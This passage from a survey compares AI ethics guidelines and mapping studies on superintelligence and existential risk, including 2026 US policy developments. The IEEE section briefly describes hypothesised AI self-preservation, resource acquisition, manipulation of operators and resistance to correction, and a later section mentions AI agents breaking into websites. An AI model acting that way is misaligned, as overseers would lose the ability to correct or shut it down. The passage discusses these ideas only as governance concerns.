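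### Explanations for the low figure

Corrêa and colleagues offer four possible reasons for the lack of attention. The AI community may think that such problems are not real, not urgent, or less urgent than others, or it may not know about issues like alignment and corrigibility (designing a system so that it lets people correct it or switch it off). For comparison, they estimate that about 2% of papers at NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine learning conference, concerned safety, even when safety includes fairness, privacy and interpretability.

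All four reasons concern the beliefs of AI researchers, but governments and companies issued nearly half of the documents. A ministry that writes about privacy and transparency may be writing about what it can regulate. The paper's explanation of why transparency became so popular in 2018 comes closer to this. It suggests that researchers already had some techniques for making models easier to interpret, and that people prefer to express concern about problems they have some idea how to solve. It contrasts transparency with truthfulness and labour rights. The explanation would work at least as well for superintelligence, since nobody in 2018 had a tested method for controlling it.

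Hagendorff's observations may also have influenced what the reviewers of the 200 documents expected to find. They list several of these observations as motivation for the review, including "the lack of discussion on long-term risks", with AGI safety and existential risks as examples. This is weaker than Hagendorff's statement that no guideline discusses these topics, but it repeats the supposed gap without checking it against the Asilomar principles.

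The age of the documents also limits the review. Nearly two thirds of the 200 date from 2017 to 2019, with 61 from 2018 alone. The review therefore mostly covers the same few years as the studies by Jobin and Hagendorff, but includes more documents from each year.

### Comparisons published in 2025

*Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) combines several earlier reviews to find principles for assessing whether an AI system is trustworthy. These reviews include the 36-document study from Harvard, the 200-document review from Brazil, Franzke's 2022 study of 70 guidelines, and a study by Attard-Frost, Ríos and Walters of 47 guidelines. The most common principles are transparency, privacy, accountability and fairness.

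The Asilomar principles can contribute to such a result only at third hand. The drafters wrote a sentence about existential risk, a reviewer classified it under a heading such as safety, and the next reviewer counted the headings. That count cannot recover the original sentence. The agreement between reviews is also weaker evidence than it looks, because their samples overlap and some chose their categories in advance, as Attard-Frost and colleagues did with four principles. Losing the reference to existential risk may not matter much for a test of trustworthiness, since an auditor can check whether a loan-scoring system explains its decisions, but existential risk is not a property to look for in such a system.

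Other comparisons moved away from statements of principle. *Ethical Concerns of Generative AI and Mitigation Strategies* (2025), a mapping study of systems that produce text, images and other content, relies on four guidelines or frameworks, chosen for their availability, authority and impact: IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard and the EU's AI Act. Only the IEEE document appeared regularly in the comparisons of 2018 and 2019. The Asilomar principles are absent, which is understandable in a study meant to find practical guidance, since they give a developer very little to implement. Jobin and colleagues would have excluded the AI Act because it is a law.

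Existential risk reappears in *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025), which compares governance frameworks from the European Union, the United States, China and IEEE. One of its recommendations is to "address long-term and existential risks" through more research funding, governance frameworks that deal explicitly with AGI, and international protocols for global catastrophic risks. This is more specific than principle 21, which requires planning and mitigation but does not specify who should do what. As in the work of Zeng and colleagues seven years earlier, the subject appears in advice on what future frameworks should contain.

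Scholars with other aims still cite Asilomar on existential risk, a subject that most mappings lost. *Mitigating Societal Cognitive Overload in the Age of AI* (2025), an essay on how too much information makes public debate harder, discusses the principles in a passage on that risk. The essay calls them a valuable initiative by experts but objects that they "notably lacked broader public input". The objection is fair, since only conference participants voted on the wording. It applies most strongly to principle 23, because a meeting of experts could hardly identify "widely shared ethical ideals" alone.

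The table compares the mappings in this group that sorted or counted principles.

| Study | Documents | Categories | Category for advanced AI | Treatment of Asilomar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | 27 | 10 topics | Yes, "AGI/ASI", but no keyword for existential risk | First in the list; cited on self-improvement, races and transparency |
| Fjeld and colleagues | 36 | 8 themes with 47 principles | No theme; one principle on long-term effects | In the sample |
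| Corrêa and colleagues | 200 | 17 principles, plus labels for each document | No principle; a label for long-term concerns that names AGI and existential risk | Very probably in the sample; mentioned in a footnote |
| *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* | Earlier reviews | 4 most common principles | Not among the four | Indirect, through the earlier reviews |

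## How other guideline sets dealt with superintelligence and existential risk

Most mapping studies have no category for superintelligence or existential risk, so they cannot show whether Asilomar was unusual in naming them, though the guideline sets themselves can. Some state a duty to do something about advanced AI, while others only mention it.

### The IEEE chapter of December 2016

Asilomar was not the first guideline set to deal with superintelligence. IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016), the first version of the engineers' guidelines, appeared on 13 December 2016, about three weeks before the Asilomar conference. One of its eight committee chapters, seven pages long, is about the safety of AGI and superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute itself only calls Asilomar "one of the earliest" sets of principles. (Its page gives a publication date of 11 August 2017, but the list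 was public by the end of January.)

The chapter starts with the objective function, the formula that defines what an AI system tries to achieve. If developers get the formula slightly wrong, the system may score well while doing something they never wanted, and a more capable system can do more damage this way. The committee cites Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argue that sufficiently capable systems will by default try to acquire resources and preserve themselves, because both help with almost any goal.

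Its second argument is that developers may find it hard to add safety late. The committee compares this to the programming language C, whose designers marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. This saved memory but made programs prone to buffer overflows, which were still among the most damaging software flaws decades later. The committee therefore wants research teams to choose methods that produce systems they can align, before those systems become powerful.

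It also calls for systems to be "safe by design", so that the precautions around them would be unnecessary if everything went to plan. A system with strong incentives to manipulate its operators does not meet this standard, even if restrictions on its actions stop it. The restrictions are still worth having, but only as a backup.

The recommendations are much more concrete than anything in Asilomar. Research teams should build secure test environments and make sure that operators can shut down or modify a system without resistance. Organisations should set up review boards of impartial experts and agree in advance which events trigger a special review, such as a system greatly exceeding expectations, improving itself rapidly or resisting correction. Researchers who think their laboratory has fallen behind on safety should be able to tell the wider research community without fear of retribution.

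Four of Asilomar's five longer-term principles have a counterpart in the chapter.

| Asilomar principle | Closest passage in the IEEE chapter | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| 19, Capability Caution | None | IEEE has no rule about what to assume |
| 20, Importance | Change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolutions | Asilomar compares it with the whole history of life |
| 21, Risks | More effort on safety as capabilities grow | Asilomar ties effort to expected impact and names existential risk |
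| 22, Recursive Self-Improvement | Special review after rapid self-improvement | Asilomar also covers systems that copy themselves |
| 23, Common Good | A norm that superintelligence should serve all humanity | Asilomar adds "rather than one state or organization" |

The difference over principle 21 could affect how much a laboratory spends on safety. A laboratory with modest systems can spend modestly under the IEEE rule, but might have to spend more under principle 21 if its research made a later catastrophe more likely.

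The IEEE text was a draft for public comment, and its "candidate recommendations" address research teams and institutions. The Asilomar AI Principles are firmer, since they are a final list and use "must" in principles 21 and 22, but they rarely specify who must act. The IEEE text is therefore the better guide for a laboratory.

The two groups of drafters were connected through Richard Mallah, who worked at the Future of Life Institute and co-chaired the IEEE initiative's AGI committee. The similarities are therefore weak evidence that the groups reached the same conclusions independently.

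IEEE released version 2 of *Ethically Aligned Design* in December 2017, according to its *EADv2 Feedback*, and kept a chapter on AGI and superintelligence. The 2019 edition has no such chapter. Floridi and Cowls used only the General Principles from version 2 for their five-principle framework, so they didn't have to fit in the chapter, which was the longest discussion of superintelligence in any of their six documents.

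### The origin of principle 23

The IEEE chapter also quotes a norm from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* that is very probably the source of principle 23's wording. Under this norm, which Bostrom calls the common good principle, people should develop superintelligence solely for everyone's benefit and "in the service of widely shared ethical ideals". Asilomar's principle 23, titled "Common Good", sets the same two conditions in reverse order and in almost the same words, without naming him.

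Asilomar added the ending "rather than one state or organization" to Bostrom's sentence, which turns a general hope into something closer to a rule against monopoly. A government could claim that its superintelligence would benefit all humanity because the government was benevolent, and critics would have little in Bostrom's sentence to cite against it. Asilomar's ending makes that claim harder to sustain, although it doesn't specify who should be in control.

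The "common good" that Floridi and Cowls list under beneficence therefore probably came from one of the best-known people to worry about superintelligence. Floridi had dismissed that worry in print.

### Two other texts from 2016

The Partnership on AI published its eight tenets when it launched in September 2016. They cover privacy, security, human rights and research that people can understand, and none is about AGI, superintelligence or existential risk. The closest is a commitment to keep AI "robust, reliable, trustworthy" and within secure constraints.

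Principle 14 and the Partnership's first tenet are worded almost identically. Since the tenets came first, any borrowing went from the Partnership to Asilomar. The same may be true of principle 4, which calls for a "culture of cooperation, trust, and transparency" among researchers. The Partnership's last tenet has the same phrase with "openness" in place of "transparency".

The US government had also written about superintelligence before Asilomar. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2016 by the Obama White House's National Science and Technology Council, describes a scenario in which superintelligent machines escape human control and people end up extinct "at worst". But it concludes that such long-term concerns should have little influence on current policy, because sensible near-term policies would be much the same whether or not the fears were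 justified. Asilomar's Principle 21, by contrast, requires people to plan for the risk of extinction.

### Guideline sets after Asilomar

OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, is almost entirely about AGI, which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI commits to using any influence it has over AGI for the benefit of all, and to avoiding uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". This commitment is close to principle 23, but the Charter does not mention superintelligence or use the term "existential risk".

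In its Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shares OpenAI's values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years. This goes further than Asilomar's principle 5, under which developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety but don't have to stop competing. The weakness of the promise is that OpenAI decides whether a rival qualifies.

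The final Montreal Declaration, from December 2018, has no principle on AGI or superintelligence. Its principle of prudence requires people who develop AI to anticipate harmful consequences as far as possible and take measures against them. This duty could apply to a superintelligent system, but it is worded generally enough to apply equally to faulty medical software.

In Europe, the expert group's draft of 18 December 2018 had a short passage on "potential longer-term concerns". Its examples were artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents and AGI that improves itself recursively without supervision. The experts then considered such scenarios very unlikely but potentially very harmful, so they recommended regular assessment. This matches the technical reading of principle 21, under which people should prepare for a huge loss even if it is unlikely. The members could not agree on the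 passage, however, and asked the public to comment on it.

The final guidelines of April 2019 kept the passage but weakened it. They moved the examples to a footnote, which adds that many people consider them unrealistic. They also dropped recursive self-improvement from the list and added superintelligence. They still recommended assessing the subject regularly. Anyone searching the final text for "superintelligence" could therefore report that the guidelines cover it, even though the experts took no position on whether it was a realistic concern.

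The OECD's recommendation, one of two sets that followed in May 2019, has no provision on AGI or superintelligence. It states that AI systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their lifecycle. Since a revision in May 2024, it has also called for ways to override, repair or shut down systems that behave in undesired ways. The revision is useful for advanced AI, but it would apply equally to other systems, such as a malfunctioning factory robot.

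The Beijing AI Principles, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and several universities and companies, do cover the subject. The last of their 15 principles, on long-term planning, encourages continuous research on the potential risks of AGI and superintelligence. Zeng and colleagues had recommended something very similar five months earlier, in a mapping study that found a gap in this area. The study probably influenced the principle, since Yi Zeng headed the academy's centre for AI ethics and safety.

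UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which its member states adopted in November 2021, has no provision on superintelligence or human extinction. It contains one other long-term concern, that AI could challenge people's sense of their own experience and agency. Under the recommendation, people should also not hand over life-and-death decisions to AI systems.

| Guideline set | AGI | Superintelligence | Existential risk | What it requires for advanced AI |
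|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI, September 2016 | No | No | No | Nothing specific |
| IEEE version 1, December 2016 | Yes | Yes | Not in the AGI chapter | Detailed draft recommendations |
| Asilomar, January 2017 | Not by name | Yes | Yes | Planning, mitigation, strict controls and shared benefit |
| OpenAI Charter, April 2018 | Yes | No | No | Commitments by OpenAI |
| Montreal Declaration, December 2018 | No | No | No | Only general prudence |
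| EU final guidelines, April 2019 | In a footnote | In a footnote | No | Regular assessment |
| OECD, May 2019 | No | No | No | Only general safety |
| Beijing AI Principles, May 2019 | Yes | Yes | No | Research on risks |
| UNESCO, November 2021 | No | No | No | Nothing specific |

### In what sense was Asilomar distinctive?

Asilomar clearly did not come first. IEEE had published its chapter earlier, and some of the 84 guideline sets collected by Jobin and colleagues are older still.

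IEEE mentioned superintelligence before the Asilomar principles did, and the Beijing principles and a footnote in a European text did so afterwards. The subject was still uncommon. The three texts from 2018 to 2021 backed by the most governments or public bodies covered it only in a footnote or not at all.

Asilomar is most distinctive in naming existential risk. Of the nine sets in the table, it is the only one that uses the term and attaches a duty to it, though the table is a small selection of prominent documents and a lesser-known set may have done the same. The IEEE committee clearly knew the idea, since it cites work by Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky on global risks from AI. But its chapter's strongest description of the stakes is the "long-term flourishing of civilization", which a reader could take to mean prosperity rather than survival.

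Asilomar also devotes an unusually large share of its principles to longer-term issues, 5 of 23 (22%). The IEEE chapter on them takes up 7 of the 80 pages of committee chapters (9%), and one of the 15 Beijing principles (7%) is about them. Asilomar's share is the largest in the table among sets meant for AI in general, although IEEE wrote far more about the subject. OpenAI's Charter devotes a much larger share to AGI, but it describes one company's mission.

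So Asilomar was distinctive in naming existential risk and in how much of a general list it gave to advanced AI.

### Official texts from 2018 to 2025

California's legislature endorsed the 23 Asilomar principles in a 2018 resolution. A further California resolution from 2023 reprints the longer-term principles in full in the version on LegiScan, a site that tracks US legislation. Such resolutions express support but create no duties for developers.

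Other governments came closer to Asilomar's concerns without citing the principles. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models, whether deliberate or unintentional. They also named control problems that arise when a system does not follow human intentions, which is the subject of Asilomar's principle 10.

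Like principle 21, the declaration uses the word "catastrophic", but it does not use "existential" or mention superintelligence. It is about "frontier" AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the time. This probably made the text easier to sign, because the governments did not need to agree on whether machines would ever far surpass people. They gave the developers of such models a particularly strong responsibility for safety, while principle 21 does not specify who is responsible.

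At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a group of AI companies promised to define intolerable levels of risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those levels. This goes further than Principle 22, which requires "strict safety and control measures" but does not set a level of risk above which a system must not be developed or deployed.

The EU's AI Act, adopted the same year, mentions models that copy themselves or train other models, which is close to principle 22. The act is binding law, but this passage is in a recital, and recitals explain a law's purpose without creating duties on their own.

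The statement from the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, departed from this trend by focusing on access to AI, jobs and sustainability. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign it.

### "Super Intelligence" as the official name for AI

In September 2026 the word "superintelligence" became much more common in US government texts, but with a different meaning. On 29 September President Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). As the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026), the order directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their communications and policy documents.

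For now, the White House's new term "superintelligence" means exactly what "artificial intelligence" means in an existing federal law. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, including film recommendation services. In Asilomar's principle 23, superintelligence means a machine far beyond human ability, so the two definitions cover almost entirely different sets of machines.

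The definition may change. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November 2026, to send the president proposed legal language. The adviser had to consider whether a new definition should modify, expand or replace the current one. Only Congress can change the law, and the order does not specify whether the proposal will become public.

The new usage would distort any comparison by keyword. Zeng and colleagues used "super intelligence", written as two words, as one of their three search terms for AGI and superintelligence. If someone repeated their search on US documents from late 2026, a notice about office software could count as covering the subject. Official attention to superintelligence would appear to rise suddenly, largely because of a change of name.

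Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the *White House Accord on Super Intelligence* the same day. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four layers of control and a plan for the companies to meet and set safety standards. The table pairs these commitments with the nearest Asilomar principles by subject only.

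| Commitment in the accord | Closest Asilomar principle |
|---|---|
| Monitor the capabilities and alignment of models during training and deployment | 10, 22 |
| Have an internal team check that the controls work | 6 |
| Bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator | None for AI in general; 8 covers audits in judicial decisions |
| Have an independent board committee oversee the process | None |
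| Meet to set standards and best practices for safety | 5 |

The accord specifies who does what much more clearly than Asilomar does. The Asilomar principles don't require auditors or board committees, and a company could endorse all 23 without any outside check. The accord also covers training, when a dangerous system might first cause trouble, and the danger of models hacking into other systems in unintended ways, which the Asilomar principles don't mention.

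The accord covers a narrower range of harms. Its monitoring commitment lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Some of these could be catastrophic, but none of the four layers mentions human extinction or recursive self-improvement, or limits who may benefit from superintelligence, which are the subjects of Principles 21 to 23. Despite its title, the accord mainly covers how companies should supervise the models they already know how to build.

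The accord differs from Asilomar even though neither is legally binding. Arnold & Porter note that voluntary commitments can gradually shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. The accord also says it "may make sense" to turn its steps into law as the technology develops. An auditor or a court could check whether a company has a board committee more easily than whether it has applied the "commensurate care and resources" that Asilomar calls for.

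Trump then set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with 120 days to report on AI risks. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the force's subjects include energy, transport, finance, agriculture, water and biosecurity. Its reported charter also proposes examining whether AI laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. Principle 21 calls for this kind of planning for risks, though the reported list has no separate item for existential risk. Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan objected that the group lacked a lasting strategy with authority from Congress.

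### The United States and China

Trump and the Chinese president Xi Jinping agreed in late September to hold talks on AI, which the White House called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the first meeting was due by November. According to the White House, both leaders also agreed to use the new term, as reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026).

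The most practical result was a channel for the US and China to warn each other about serious AI incidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy analyst Paul Triolo says that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. He adds that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be. Neither step is easy, and the channel can hardly work if a government learns of an incident from the news rather than from the company involved.

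Asilomar has nothing like this. Its principles on cooperation concern researchers, developers and policy-makers, and states appear only in principle 23 and, indirectly, in principle 18 on an arms race in autonomous weapons. The two governments went beyond the 2017 text here, though for practical reasons that need not involve superintelligence.

In November, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, expected the two sides to use the talks to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". After the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve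 humans, Bessent says*.

The agreement is close to Asilomar's principle 16, on human choice over what to delegate, and is also relevant to principle 18. But its scope is unclear. Bessent first spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major" military actions and operations. The second version would leave room for an autonomous drone to attack a single vehicle. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the meeting contains the agreement, so there is no text to settle which version is correct.

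The Chinese account is more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua, which reported that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control". This wording covers more than weapons and would fit principle 22 as well. Xi and President Biden had already reached a narrower agreement in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

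The two governments are far from Asilomar's principle 23. Bessent said that American laboratories must keep their technological lead and described tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips. A state that wants to stay ahead can still intend to share the benefits, but it has not accepted that superintelligence should be for all humanity "rather than one state". None of the reports connects the accord or the talks with Asilomar, and the shared vocabulary is not evidence of a connection, because the White House defines the main term so differently.

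The older meaning is still used alongside the new one. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay called "Superintelligence is Arriving", in which he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a system a thousand times more capable than they are in every field. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and called for a ban on "artificial superintelligence". A ban would be stricter than principle 23, which allows developers to build superintelligence on certain conditions. Under the executive order's definition, her proposal could sound like a ban on all AI.

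## What the comparisons can and cannot show

The Asilomar principles include a duty concerning existential risk, and hardly any other prominent guidelines do, so existential risk will score low in a study that counts documents. Scholars have questioned what such scores mean, and most of their objections apply to mapping studies in general.

### Frequency and importance

A count rewards what many issuers repeat, so a concern that few of them share scores low whatever its merit. Rudschies, Schneider and Simon, in *Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate*, tested this by coding 40 guideline sets from 2016 to 2019 and comparing three types of issuer. Their percentages correspond to these numbers of documents:

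| Principle | Public bodies (14) | Expert groups (14) | Private issuers (12) | All (40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 14 | 13 | 11 | 38 |
| Explainability | 13 | 12 | 6 | 31 |
| Alignment with human values | 13 | 4 | 6 | 23 |
| Intelligibility | 9 | 10 | 3 | 22 |
| Freedom | 10 | 9 | 0 | 19 |
| Sustainability | 8 | 5 | 2 | 15 |

Most public bodies and most expert groups mention freedom, but no private issuer does, so it falls two documents short of a majority. Rudschies and colleagues conclude that ranking principles by frequency reflects the dominant viewpoints and can leave out values that matter to a minority.

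They also found that private issuers tend to choose principles for which laws or technical solutions already exist. In 2019 neither existed for existential risk from AI, so companies had a reason to leave it out even if they thought it was important. However, OpenAI's Charter shows that a company could still write about advanced AI.

The "core" principles also vary from study to study. Rudschies et al. compared the lists in Jobin et al., Hagendorff, Fjeld et al. and Floridi et al., and found only justice and fairness in all four. Some of the variation comes from different samples and methods, and Floridi et al. did not rank principles by frequency. But if how often a principle appears measured its importance, studies of such similar documents should agree more closely.

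The usual reply is that mapping studies set out to find agreement, not truth. Ryan and Stahl (2020), in *Artificial intelligence ethics guidelines for developers and users*, are explicit about this. They compiled instructions for developers and users from 91 sets of guidelines, most of them from the collection of Jobin and colleagues, and name Asilomar as a prominent example of such guidelines. Many of their sentences begin "AI organisations should", but they explain that they do not endorse the guidance and that checking its ethical justification was outside the scope of their paper.

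Lawmakers can use counts of how often principles appear in guidelines to learn what issuers already accept, but not to decide which dangers deserve the most money. Ienca and Vayena nevertheless treated the five most frequent principles as priority areas for oversight.

The objection doesn't show that existential risk is important, either, since many ideas are rare because they are bad. The case for principle 21 has to rest on evidence about how likely and how severe the risk is, and comparing guidelines can't provide that evidence, however many are included.

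### Agreement under broad headings

Grouping is open to a different objection, that broad headings produce some of the agreement found under them. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, calls terms such as fairness and dignity "essentially contested concepts", which people can interpret in conflicting ways sincerely and for good reasons. For example, two banks might both promise fair lending, where one means the same rule for every applicant and the other means similar approval rates across ethnic groups, and the conflict would appear only when somebody had to write the software.

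Mittelstadt adds that agreement on a principle does not justify the rules derived from it. Someone has to turn the principle into norms and the norms into technical requirements, and each step involves new moral choices that need their own defence. AI development mostly lacks the review committees, licensing, case precedents and sanctions that help with this in medicine, along with a common aim like the patient's health. So a study that sorts AI guidelines under the principles of medical ethics should not assume that those principles will work as well in AI as they do in medicine.

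Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019) argue in *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* that phrases like "the benefit of humanity" are popular because they commit people to so little. A pledge not to develop autonomous weapons is specific enough to hold a company to, but many people reject it. A study that looks for the widest agreement will therefore tend to find vague wording.

Another concern is that principles can conflict. The House of Lords committee wrote that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial effect on someone's life unless it can fully explain its decisions. Some systems that diagnose illness more accurately than doctors cannot give such an explanation, so the rule could lead to preventable deaths. A count would show support for both beneficence and transparency, but not that a hospital may have to choose between them.

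The Asilomar principles contain a similar conflict. Principle 4 promotes transparency among researchers, while principle 22 requires strict control of self-improving systems. A laboratory that discovered how to build such a system might have to keep the method secret to keep the technology under control. The list doesn't rank one principle above the other.

The figures from Rudschies and colleagues give some idea of how much variation a broad heading can hide. Transparency appears in 38 of their 40 documents, including 11 of the 12 from private issuers, but only 3 of those 12 include the demand that people be able to understand AI systems and their decisions. A study that put both demands under "transparency" would correctly report that nearly all the documents use the word. It would miss that most private issuers had not promised to make their systems and decisions understandable, which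 might matter most to someone who has just been refused a loan. Jobin and colleagues do describe such differences in their text, so readers will miss them mainly if they look only at the totals.

Some of the vagueness was already in the Asilomar principles before scholars grouped them. In Conn (2017), *Joshua Greene Interview*, the psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene says the challenge in crafting the principles was making them "general enough". At least 90% of participants had to support each principle, so specific wording would have been harder to pass.

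### The water boiler test

Héder (2020), in *A criticism of AI ethics guidelines*, tests how much of a guideline is specific to AI by replacing "AI" with "water boiler" and checking whether the sentence still makes sense. The OECD's demand that AI systems be robust, secure and safe throughout their lifecycle applies just as well to boilers, as does the EU expert group's principle that AI systems should not cause harm. He concludes that the concerns most specific to AI are transparency and human oversight.

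Boiler explosions were common in the nineteenth century, partly because of reckless cost-cutting. American engineers produced a code in 1884 that became law in 1907 and set maximum pressures in pounds per square inch. Nobody has an equivalent number for AI, so committees write general advice for developers, who must work out how to guide systems that will make their own decisions. Héder thinks this distance between the committees and the systems' decisions may explain why the guidelines are often too abstract to be effective.

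Asilomar is not among the seven documents he examines closely, but the test works on it too. Principle 5, against cutting corners on safety, would have been good advice for boiler makers, as would principle 6, on safety. Principles 19, 20, 22 and 23 become absurd, since nobody needs to be cautious about assuming limits on what boilers can do, or to control a boiler that improves its own design. Principle 21 would still make grammatical sense, but boilers do not threaten humanity with extinction.

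The longer-term principles are thus among the most AI-specific in the list, and the mapping studies mostly failed to capture them. This is probably because headings broad enough to cover many documents tend to also apply to technologies other than AI.

### What defenders of principles reply

Whittlestone and colleagues want to keep principles because they think short lists help people from different fields agree on what to discuss, and can be a basis for standards and law. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) goes further and proposes using an organisation's declared principles as a "North Star" for internal audits. Before a model's release, auditors would look for ways it could fail to meet those principles.

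An auditor could check a principle with a testable meaning, for example by comparing a company's privacy promise with its handling of data. Principle 21 would be harder to check. The auditor could ask to see a plan for catastrophic risks, but would have no standard for deciding whether the effort was "commensurate" with them.

Another reply is that the field has matured. According to *AI virtues* (2020), later principles are far more nuanced and less abstract than the first AI ethics codes. It cites a 2017 text by the Future of Life Institute, presumably the Asilomar list, for those first codes. This may be true on average, but IEEE's guidelines became less detailed on superintelligence when the 2019 edition dropped the chapter on it.

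### Who is in the sample

Every mapping study is limited to guidelines that researchers can find, so it reflects the habits of the people who write and publish them. Rudschies and colleagues used only English documents and acknowledge that the Global South is badly underrepresented. Héder also used only English documents. The language of a collection can affect which values seem universal. For example, Whittlestone and colleagues suggest that more individualist cultures may put more weight on personal privacy than collectivist ones.

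The mix of issuers also affects the shares. Freedom has a share of 47.5% in a sample where 12 of the 40 issuers are private. Without those 12, its share would be 68%. If half the issuers were private and the shares within each group stayed the same, it would be about 34%. Nobody can say which mix is correct, because there is no complete register of guideline sets and no obvious reason to give a car company's principles the same weight as a parliament's.

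A more global sample might not contain less about superintelligence. The Beijing AI Principles, which cover it, appeared a month after Jobin and colleagues stopped adding documents. One text is weak evidence, but it counts against the idea that only Western issuers worry about the subject.

Overlap between guidelines is also harder to interpret when the documents draw on one another. Whittlestone and colleagues asked in early 2019 whether the overlap showed a deep consensus, reached independently, or a shallow one among groups that had "read similar papers". The near-identical sentences in the Asilomar principles, the Partnership on AI's tenets and the European Group on Ethics' statement suggest that at least some of the consensus was shallow.

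Suppose that 50 documents in a collection support shared benefit, and that 20 of them took the idea from one of the other 30. The count would be 50, but only 30 issuers would have arrived at the idea independently. The other 20 documents would still show that more people found the idea acceptable, since their drafters could have left it out.

Héder also asks whom the drafters represent. He describes most guidelines as "armchair" work by a small subculture, refined through debate and invited comments. He names the EU and IEEE texts as exceptions because their drafters asked for outside comments. Asilomar fits the "armchair" description. A collection of 200 such documents is not a survey of the public. Héder doubts that the most popular view is always the right one to implement, so a public survey would not settle which view to implement either.

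### The case against covering superintelligence

Some critics think the subject doesn't belong in guideline sets, or at least that Asilomar's drafters were the wrong people to include it. Blue and Hogan (2024) make the most direct criticism in *Getting democracy wrong*, where they argue that the Asilomar process promoted longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future is a moral priority, and that it restricted public involvement and strengthened industry's control over AI governance.

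They compare the AI conference with an earlier one at the same place. In 1975, 140 scientists, mainly molecular biologists, met at Asilomar with a few lawyers and journalists to discuss recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They agreed on safeguards that allowed research to resume after a voluntary pause. Many scientists consider this a model of responsible self-regulation. Critics object that it let the people who developed the technology decide which of its dangers mattered, and that it reduced a public question to one of laboratory safety. At an anniversary meeting 25 years later, the participants, many of them organisers of the original conferences, agreed that the model no longer suited the field, partly because commercial interests had grown.

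The criticism of who took part is strong, because invited experts wrote the list at a meeting on behalf of "all humanity". The claim about longtermism needs more care. Blue and Hogan write that the principles assume AI will develop superintelligence, but principle 19 cites the lack of consensus and only warns against assuming upper limits on AI's capabilities. If the aim was to set the agenda for later guidelines, it largely failed on longtermism, because later drafters repeated Asilomar's concern for human control but rarely its concern for human extinction.

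The charge of industry control fits the 2017 text better than it fits the Future of Life Institute's later positions. The principles are voluntary and contain no outside checks. But in 2023 the institute called for a pause on training the most powerful systems, and in 2025 for a prohibition on superintelligence, neither of which would have been good for AI companies' business.

In *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer*, Greene, Hoffmann and Stark examined seven statements issued between December 2015 and May 2018 and criticized their shared assumptions about who should decide and what counts as a solution. They found a deterministic and "expert-driven" view, in which AI will come anyway and the ethical task is to build it better. The statements gave little sense that people could limit AI, and often left out social justice as an explicit goal.

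Neither Asilomar nor any other document from its issuer is among the seven documents, so the study's findings are not evidence about it. OpenAI's founding statement is the closest of the seven in subject. The study's description still fits principle 23 quite well, since that principle sets conditions for building superintelligence without addressing whether anyone should build it. The description is a weaker fit for principle 18, which opposes an arms race in autonomous weapons.

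In *Uses and Abuses of AI Ethics*, Frank and Klincewicz say they think AI has taken attention from poverty, climate change and war, which compete with it for limited money, research time and news coverage. They also list the usual objections to speculation about future technology: it is uncertain, can be sloppy, can cause unwarranted hype or fear, and can distract from urgent problems. But they reject a blanket ban on such speculation, and distinguish thought experiments from attempts at prediction.

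Their argument about cost would apply to much of AI ethics, including work on biased algorithms, and not only to superintelligence. Their remedy would not widen the debate much, because they want people with doctoral-level training in moral philosophy to do most of the work, though they warn that this could exclude the communities that AI affects most.

### The case for early planning

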